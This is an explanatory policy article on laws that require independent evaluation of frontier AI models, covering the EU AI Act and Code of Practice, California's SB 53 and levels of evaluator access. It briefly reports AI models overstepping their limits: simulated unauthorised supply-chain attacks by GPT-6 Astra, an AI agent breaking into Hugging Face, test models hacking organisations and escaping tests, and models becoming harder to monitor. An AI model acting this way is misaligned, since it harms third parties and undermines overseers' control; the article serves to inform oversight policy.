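# Laws That Require Independent Evaluation of AI Models as Their Risk Rises

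## What independent evaluation is and why access to dangerous models is disputed

In an independent evaluation of an AI model, people who do not work for its developer test its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Such testing began as a voluntary practice, with the developer choosing the testers and setting their terms. The European Union and Illinois have since added outside checks to their rules, California and New York rely mainly on published disclosures, and several bills are before Congress. All of these measures target severe harms, such as large cyberattacks, from "frontier" models, the few most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

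Laws that require independent evaluation all face the same conflict. The more dangerous a model is, the more the public gains when someone other than its maker examines it, but the more the public stands to lose if the examiner's access leaks.

Independent evaluation helps mostly because developers have mixed motives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, likewise warns in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, though it also found that companies' internal testing was more mature at the time than anything outsiders offered. Developers accept part of the argument for outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external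 testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders in.

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, according to The Next Web, withheld it from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities. Within the month, a group of outsiders was using it. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said that one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's and that the group guessed the model's location from details of the company's past practices that hackers had obtained elsewhere. The group reportedly launched no attacks. Because the group gained access through a vendor, the episode is limited evidence about assessors in particular, but each additional party with access is another possible source of unauthorized use.

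Reviewers have abused their position in other industries. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. They consider similar abuse at an AI company unlikely.

### What each party learns

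Information about a model passes from the developer to the assessor, then to the regulator and the public, and later recipients usually get less of it. The developer holds the training data, the results of its own tests and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

An assessor sees what the developer agrees to show or what a law makes it show. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and the rest worked under confidential contracts. Some companies have since offered more access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive source code and training data and speak with staff, among other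 things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall well short of that because OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Anthropic has offered the consultancy Accenture access comparable to an employee's. But the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes, so more access would not settle whether Accenture is independent.

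A regulator works largely from the company's safety framework (its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks), its reports of test results and, under some laws, an auditor's findings. Brundage and colleagues would give some regulators the full audit report and the public a summary or a redacted version. Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much a public version can leave out. Under the terms, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts weaken its conclusions.

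Assessors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

### Three things that laws call assessment

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (adversarial testing) interchangeably, and Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, blames this for mismatched expectations. This is a problem for legislators because a company can undergo an "assessment" without anyone examining the model itself.

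*Testing the model* means giving it questions or tasks and studying what it does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) separates tests of what a system can do from tests that look for bad conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, for bad conduct. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

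*Auditing the company* means comparing its conduct with a law or with its own safety framework. The auditor reads internal reports, interviews staff and checks whether the promised controls exist. A company can pass this kind of compliance review even if its framework is weak. Homewood and colleagues distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework itself is good enough.

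*Reviewing security* means checking whether a thief, a spy or a disgruntled employee could steal the weights or tamper with the model. Of the three, this is the most familiar in ordinary business. Anthropic already holds an outside certificate under ISO 27001, a general information-security standard.

Testing can measure how much a new model could help with cyberattacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at 63% of the easier challenges in a suite of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results depend on how much effort the tester makes. When AISI had several models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the models kept getting further as AISI let them process more text, so a poor score may only mean that the tester stopped early. Scores also can't show whether the developer ignored its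 own warning signs or whether an intruder could copy the model.

An audit of the developer could reveal that it had skipped a cyber test its framework required, or had released the model before the responsible executive approved it. The audit would miss a hacking skill that neither the framework nor the internal tests covered. A security review could find a poorly guarded copy of the weights on a research server, but it would not show whether the model was worth stealing.

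A gap in one area can undo protections in another. For example, filters on the public product do nothing once somebody steals the weights and runs the model without them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest.

### Four steps of access

Depth of access is how much an assessor can see and do. It can be divided into four levels, although researchers draw the lines in different places.

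At the shallowest level of access, the assessor sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer would. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this "black-box" access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. But when a model refuses a request, such as writing an attack program, the assessor cannot easily tell whether the model could have done it.

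In the next step, the developer removes the safeguards, either by supplying a helpful-only version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or by switching off the classifiers, the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The assessor can then estimate what the model would do for someone who had defeated its protections. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use such a version in a real cyberattack. Honest evaluators can also run into problems. On 28 July, while AISI was testing a model with the filters off and access to the open internet, its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network.

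At the third step, the assessor examines the model's chain of thought, which is the text in which it works through a problem before answering, and its activations, which are the numerical states of the network as it runs. The chain of thought can help to show whether a model failed at a task or held back. Assessors can use activations to search for hidden behaviour that prompting alone would miss. Internal data also reveals trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each word.

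The deepest level of access adds the model's weights and the company's records. Assessors can retrain the model to bring out latent abilities, read incident reports and decision logs, and ask staff what happened. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to the records "outside-the-box" and argues that it lets auditors examine how a developer built the model and target their tests better. The conflict between scrutiny and exposure is sharpest at this level because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says, stronger access generally brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

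The steps do not always build on one another. A compliance auditor may read years of internal records and never send the model a prompt. An assessor can also work with the weights while they stay on the developer's servers, which reduces the risk of theft. Access is also of little use without enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days in most cases.

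### Why the trigger is usually training compute

A law needs a trigger, a condition that brings its duties into force. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes, so legislators chose training compute as the trigger instead of danger itself. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP.

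Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the advantages of using training compute to decide which models to regulate. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and the firm that rents out the computers can confirm it without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies. In the paper's example, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US state laws would take about 10,000 such chips a year.

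Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, and using capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute is a rough guide to capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk. Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24, and it finds no existing threshold that counts the compute used to run a model.

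A law's requirements above its threshold matter as much as where the threshold is set. A *threshold duty* applies once a model or company crosses the threshold, and stays the same however far beyond it the model goes. A *deepening duty* grows with each further level of danger. For example, two models might exceed the same compute threshold, but one can repeat published attacks while the other can break into a well-defended network unaided. Under a threshold duty, both developers must complete the same test or report. Under a deepening duty, the developer of the more dangerous model would also have to give assessors more time or access to the model's internals.

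Charnock and colleagues sketch a scale of access for evaluators, in which prompting alone might be enough for a minor update, while a large gain in capability could justify full access to the model's internals. Cost is one argument for such a scale. Brundage and colleagues guess, with much uncertainty, that their lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the most demanding kinds several million dollars a year. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which level a model has reached, and at present that is usually the developer, applying risk tiers (levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are due) that it defined itself.

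There are four competing positions on what the law should require. Some people want independent assessors to examine models before release, with deeper testing as the danger rises and more access as the models become more capable. Advocates of disclosure first would require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but would leave outside testing largely voluntary. Supporters of company audits want a qualified outsider to check that a developer follows the law and its own rules, whether or not anyone retests the model. Opponents of compulsory access for private outsiders consider the exposure too risky, and would rather leave the most dangerous models to their developers and government testers.

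## The case for outside testing that deepens with danger: the EU rules

The European Union comes closest to requiring that outsiders test dangerous models before release, and test them more deeply as the danger grows. The argument for such a rule starts with competition. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said in October 2026 that some AI companies were under pressure and that there was a clear danger that they would release products they had not tested enough, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. A company in that position should not be the only judge of whether its model is safe. A second opinion matters more as models become more dangerous, because underestimating a model that writes mediocre phishing emails does little harm, while underestimating one that can take over a hospital's network harms people outside the company.

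Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the drafting of the EU's detailed rulebook for these models, make the same point in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They write that the degree of scrutiny "should be proportionate to the systemic risks", and they invoke the precautionary principle for risks on which there is still too little scientific data for a complete assessment. In a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the people who drafted the safety rules admit to difficult trade-offs but call the result "the best framework of its kind in the world".

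Civil society groups mostly want the EU to use the rules it has. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the group SaferAI, who wants regulators to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. In November a coalition including The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the EU should enforce its rules in full. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the coalition said that the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and that AI systems have already attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them.

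### Three layers of law

The binding duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. They apply to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, lists four duties. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

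None of these duties requires a developer to let outsiders test the model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, developers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A developer could read the "or" as permission to do all its testing in-house.

The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter turns the Act's short duties into detailed commitments and adds others, including outside testing. Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard is available, but following the Code protects a company less than meeting a standard would. A company that meets a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, whereas Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive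 evidence of compliance.

The Commission can test a model whether or not its developer has signed the code of practice. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before the Commission requests access to the model, the AI Office may question the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must state the Commission's reasons and set a deadline.

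The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which supplies the practical rules, lets the Commission demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It mentions source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the tests secret. By contrast, OpenAI can withhold material under its voluntary agreement with Apollo.

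When choosing experts, the Commission must also consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Banning experts with recent contracts would probably have been a mistake, because developers have often already hired the organisations that know frontier models best. Developers can object to an expert if they give reasons, but they do not choose the expert themselves.

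A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if an initial examination finds that the developer has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage.

However, the Commission does not have to evaluate any particular model, and a developer does not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing its model. Routine outside testing therefore depends on the Code.

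### When a developer must bring in outsiders

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own teams' testing. These tests are part of a full risk assessment, which signatories carry out before they put a model on the EU market. They must repeat it when something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable and, with some exceptions, every six months for their most capable models. They can reuse earlier work that still applies.

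Every full assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Because the full assessment is tied to placing a model on the market, a developer that uses a model only inside the company may never have to complete it. The developer must still run lighter tests throughout development, but these need not meet the standards of Appendix 3 or involve outsiders.

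*Independence* has a fairly strict definition. An evaluator may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition does not mention payment itself, so a developer can presumably pay for an evaluation. The hard cases will be evaluators who earn much of their income from one company or do other business with it. Accenture would be a hard case because of its ties to Anthropic.

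*Qualification* requires expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and suitable information security. Evaluators who will see trade secrets must also agree to protect them. The Code lists credentials for evaluation teams, such as a PhD, having designed a widely used test or three years of relevant work, but these are only indications. That flexibility makes sense because a good hacker may have no degree.

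The developer, not the evaluators, decides whether the risks are acceptable and explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must describe whether and how the outside findings influenced the decision, why the developer chose these evaluators and what access they had. It must also include any available reports from the evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality obligations.

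Developers must normally submit the Model Report by the day of the release, though the AI Office may allow another 15 business days if it receives an interim version. The AI Office could therefore first learn of an evaluator's alarm on the day customers start using the model. This requirement is much weaker than a licence, which would require the regulator to approve the model before its release. A developer still takes a risk by ignoring a bad result, because it must give the regulator evidence that it knew about the result.

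### Two ways out

A developer can skip outside testing if the new model is *similarly safe or safer* than a model that has already passed. Appendix 2 explains the comparison in two stages.

The developer first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or a later one that has gone through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The developer must know the reference model well, and a developer that built the model itself is presumed to. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

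The developer then compares the new model with the reference. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on relevant light-weight benchmarks (quick standard tests), although the developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known differences between the models, such as in their architecture or safeguards, that could make the new one materially more dangerous.

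The comparison applies to each risk separately. Suppose a developer releases a model that is no better than its predecessor at cyberattacks but much better at planning biology experiments. The developer could skip the outside cyber tests but would still need outside biological tests.

I think this exemption is reasonable in principle, because there are few evaluators and examining every minor update would waste their time.

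It also cannot cover the largest jumps in ability. For instance, after Irregular's results, OpenAI could hardly have called GPT-6 Astra similarly safe to GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber risk.

The detailed rules are less strict than the principle. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. Appendix 2 also does not appear to stop a developer from comparing each release with the one just before it, so ten small gains, each too minor to count, could add up to a large one without any outside test. The Code limits this by requiring a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped, which is a long time to keep a model in use after the argument for its safety has failed.

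The other exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also count the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A developer could plausibly fail to find an outside evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) found that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum's members are AI developers, so it has an interest in the matter, but others have noticed the same shortage. The Code also sets no minimum for what a developer must offer evaluators. A company that offered low pay and a tight schedule might receive no acceptable applications and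 still claim to have searched.

The best reply is that a developer must justify either exemption to the AI Office in its Model Report. OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations in a single month, so it would struggle to argue that it could not find an outside tester. That argument is more believable from a small company, which can ask the AI Office for help, or for an unusual risk such as large-scale manipulation. The exemptions are broadly worded, and how often developers can use them in practice depends on whether the AI Office reads the justifications closely and rejects the poor ones.

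### What the evaluators receive

An evaluator can do little if the developer provides only a customer account and a few days for testing. Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluation teams need, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators.

The list of access includes the model's chain of thought, its activations, its logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next word), and its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output). Evaluators should also be able to use the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if there is one. The model weights are not on the list. Developers must weigh the security risks of deeper access and protect against them.

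All of this applies only "as appropriate". That phrase allows access to increase with danger, because an evaluator looking for a hidden tendency to deceive needs access to more of the model's internals than one checking a minor update. It also leaves room for a developer to decide that less access is appropriate, and the Code has no table matching access to levels of danger. However, the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, with no mention of the developer's convenience, which gives an evaluator some support in a dispute.

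Evaluators should also receive background information, such as the model's specification, the standing instructions it runs under, relevant training data and past test results. With past results, outside evaluators can look for what the developer missed instead of repeating its tests.

Evaluators need time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. Still, a developer that allowed only one week, as outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, would need a good explanation.

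The computing budget directly affects test results. AISI's simulated network attack showed that a model can look weaker than it is when the budget runs out. The Code therefore calls for a budget large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It also calls for engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators should also try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it would. A modest attempt might do for a risk that involves amateurs, but evaluators need the tools and persistence of professionals when the risk involves a professional hacking group. This is the clearest way the Code makes testing more thorough as danger rises, because the effort required depends on the threat rather than the developer's budget.

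The appendices are now also used to assess companies that never signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares them with the outside testing of eight developers, including Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

### Free access after release

Before release, a few evaluators chosen by the developer test the model under a launch deadline. Measure 3.5 of the Code opens the model to others after release. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide this access online, on their own premises or on hardware they supply.

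Researchers can apply, and the developer must publish its criteria for choosing among them. It may set stricter criteria for the version without safeguards than for the public one. A university group that could never win a testing contract might gain access this way. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies here, but the one for a failed search does not.

Developers may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they may not train the model on the tests without permission.

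Measure 3.5 also protects evaluators from legal and technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. It is less clear whether the protection covers a researcher who finds a flaw as an ordinary customer without applying for access.

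The timing limits what Measure 3.5 can achieve. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability after release can get the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but if the weights are already public, nobody can recall the copies.

### From the first draft to the final text

The drafters included outside testing in the Code from the first draft, of November 2024, which asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports. The draft suggested the AI Office as one of the testers, and the experts might also review evidence that the developer had collected. The Decoder pointed out at the time that the Act did not provide for such outside audits, and this remains the main legal weakness of the duty.

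The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The drafters then reorganised the rules, and the final safety chapter, published in July, has ten. Outside testing is covered in an appendix on model evaluations instead of in a separate commitment. Signatories are still bound by it because they commit to evaluating their models as the appendix specifies.

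The final text is more precise than the passage in the first draft, but its testing duty is easier to avoid. It replaces "sufficient" testing with a list of what evaluators should receive, a definition of independence and the two exemptions. The duty no longer includes the AI Office among the testers, although the Office can still test under Article 92. It also omits the outside review of the developer's evidence, which would have brought the Code closer to an audit of the company.

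The precision probably justifies what the drafters gave up for it. A developer could have satisfied a duty of "sufficient" testing with a few days of prompting, and the AI Office would have had little basis for objecting.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers outside testing. Meta did not sign.

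Refusing to sign the Code does not release Meta from Article 55. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Act does not define. Meta could argue that thorough internal testing is adequate, and the "or" in Recital 114 would help its case. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing, which the Code describes and which now includes outside evaluators. No public ruling has settled whether internal testing is enough.

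The Code is therefore formally non-binding, as its critics say. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but breaking a promise in the Code does not automatically break the Act. A signatory that skipped its outside tests would lose its easiest proof of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed to evaluate the model or reduce its risks properly.

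The pressure to follow the Code is still considerable. A company that doesn't follow it must develop and defend its own method without knowing what the Commission will accept. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code already works as the default standard for everyone, though a court might still disagree.

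### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It gained that power during a run of accidents. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

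AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A whistleblower could tell the office about a sham search for evaluators, which testing the model would not reveal. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records that the rules for Article 92 evaluations entered into force on 10 August.

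The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety and security, specifically including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that fails to comply can be fined under Article 101.

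In October Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, dpa reports. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing.

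Whether four months of letters is a slow start or a normal one depends on what comes next. The November open letter asks the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, which suggests that its writers knew of no such step so far. The letter also concedes much of the critics' case, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power, test results and the like. An Article 92 evaluation of even one model would show whether the AI Office can check such claims.

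The accidents have also exposed a dispute about when the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can act after an escape but has no clear power to send in evaluators beforehand. The article adds that such a broad interpretation could lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the companies.

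## The case for disclosure first: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's Code calls for developers to bring in outside testers now, while qualified testers are still scarce. California and New York instead started by requiring developers to publish their safety rules and report on their own tests, giving outside evaluation time to grow before anyone has to use it.

The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the work. Under their motto, "trust but verify", the state would trust companies to design their own safety practices, but somebody would check their claims.

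### Why publication might come first

Legislators have to write rules before they know how large the risks are. If they prescribe tests too early, they may write poor methods into law, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Disclosure offers a way out because it produces evidence while burdening companies fairly little. If the published tests show a lot of danger, legislators can use the results to write stricter rules.

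Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, and companies have kept such knowledge to themselves before. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. They want developers to publish, among other things, their risks and safeguards, cybersecurity practices and pre-release tests, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

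A company can quietly drop a voluntary policy, but once the law requires it to publish and follow the policy, breaking that policy is an offence. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* adds that published policies could help judges and juries in later lawsuits decide what counts as reasonable care.

The case against requiring outside evaluation immediately is that the profession is not ready. People who commented on a draft of the California report in March 2025 pointed to immature evaluators, missing standards and difficulty getting access to models. Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside assessments lack features that are normal in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Evaluators also sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed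 to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has written California legislation on AI auditors, sees this as a possible conflict of interest. An early mandate could therefore give weak inspections legal authority, and the public might trust the label "independently tested" more than the tests deserved.

This is a good argument for waiting, but not for stopping at disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues call third-party risk assessment "essential", because a developer can disclose only what it has found out itself. They think outsiders are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and are free of commercial ties. A law that starts with disclosure therefore needs a way to move from publication to verification.

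### What SB 53 makes developers do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, defined by training compute and revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents.

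The developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, and the state requires it to follow them. A developer that promises a cyber test before every launch and then skips one has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer must review its framework every year, and after any material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

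The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. The public can read the report, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, whereas the EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office. But outside experts may first see the transparency report on the day customers get the model.

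Unlike the EU's full risk assessment, SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The developers write the summaries, which are confidential.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue over a breach of the reporting duties. For a company just large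 enough to fall under the law, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

### What the law says about outside evaluators

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. The transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Neither provision requires a developer to use outside evaluators, so a company could report that it used none and still comply.

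A company that promises outside testing in its framework has to keep the promise until it changes the framework. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks. If a developer writes that it may consult outside experts where appropriate, the Attorney General has almost nothing to enforce.

The July 2025 draft would have required much more disclosure. A developer would have had to publish how much time and access its outside assessors received before release, whether they were independent, and whether it had restricted their work or what they could tell the public and officials. Under the enacted text, a developer can report that outsiders took part without saying whether they had a week or a month.

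Anyone who believes in disclosure first should find this cut hard to defend. Publishing the terms of an evaluation puts very little burden on a company, and it would have shown legislators how well voluntary outside testing was working.

The draft also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. The official summary of the enacted law describes this protection only for "covered employees".

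### How the audit duty disappeared

California's legislature first passed an audit requirement in 2024, in SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards. It also contained more controversial provisions, including a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

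Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out the largest models although smaller ones might become just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions. He also wanted rules based on firmer evidence. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes his veto message at length, and the extract contains no complaint about audits. Transformer attributes the veto to industry pressure. On either account, the veto shows little about whether auditing was a bad idea.

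Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, had no audit clause when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. The committee thought large developers should not evaluate themselves, and Wiener agreed to add an audit clause. From 1 January 2030, it would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year.

The auditor would have judged whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, but would not have tested the model itself. The auditor would also have listed any passages too unclear for anyone to judge compliance, which would have discouraged vague promises. The developer would have had to hand over everything it produced under the act, plus any other material the auditor reasonably needed. Each audit would have required at least one specialist in corporate compliance and one in AI model safety, and the Attorney General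 would have received a summary within 30 days.

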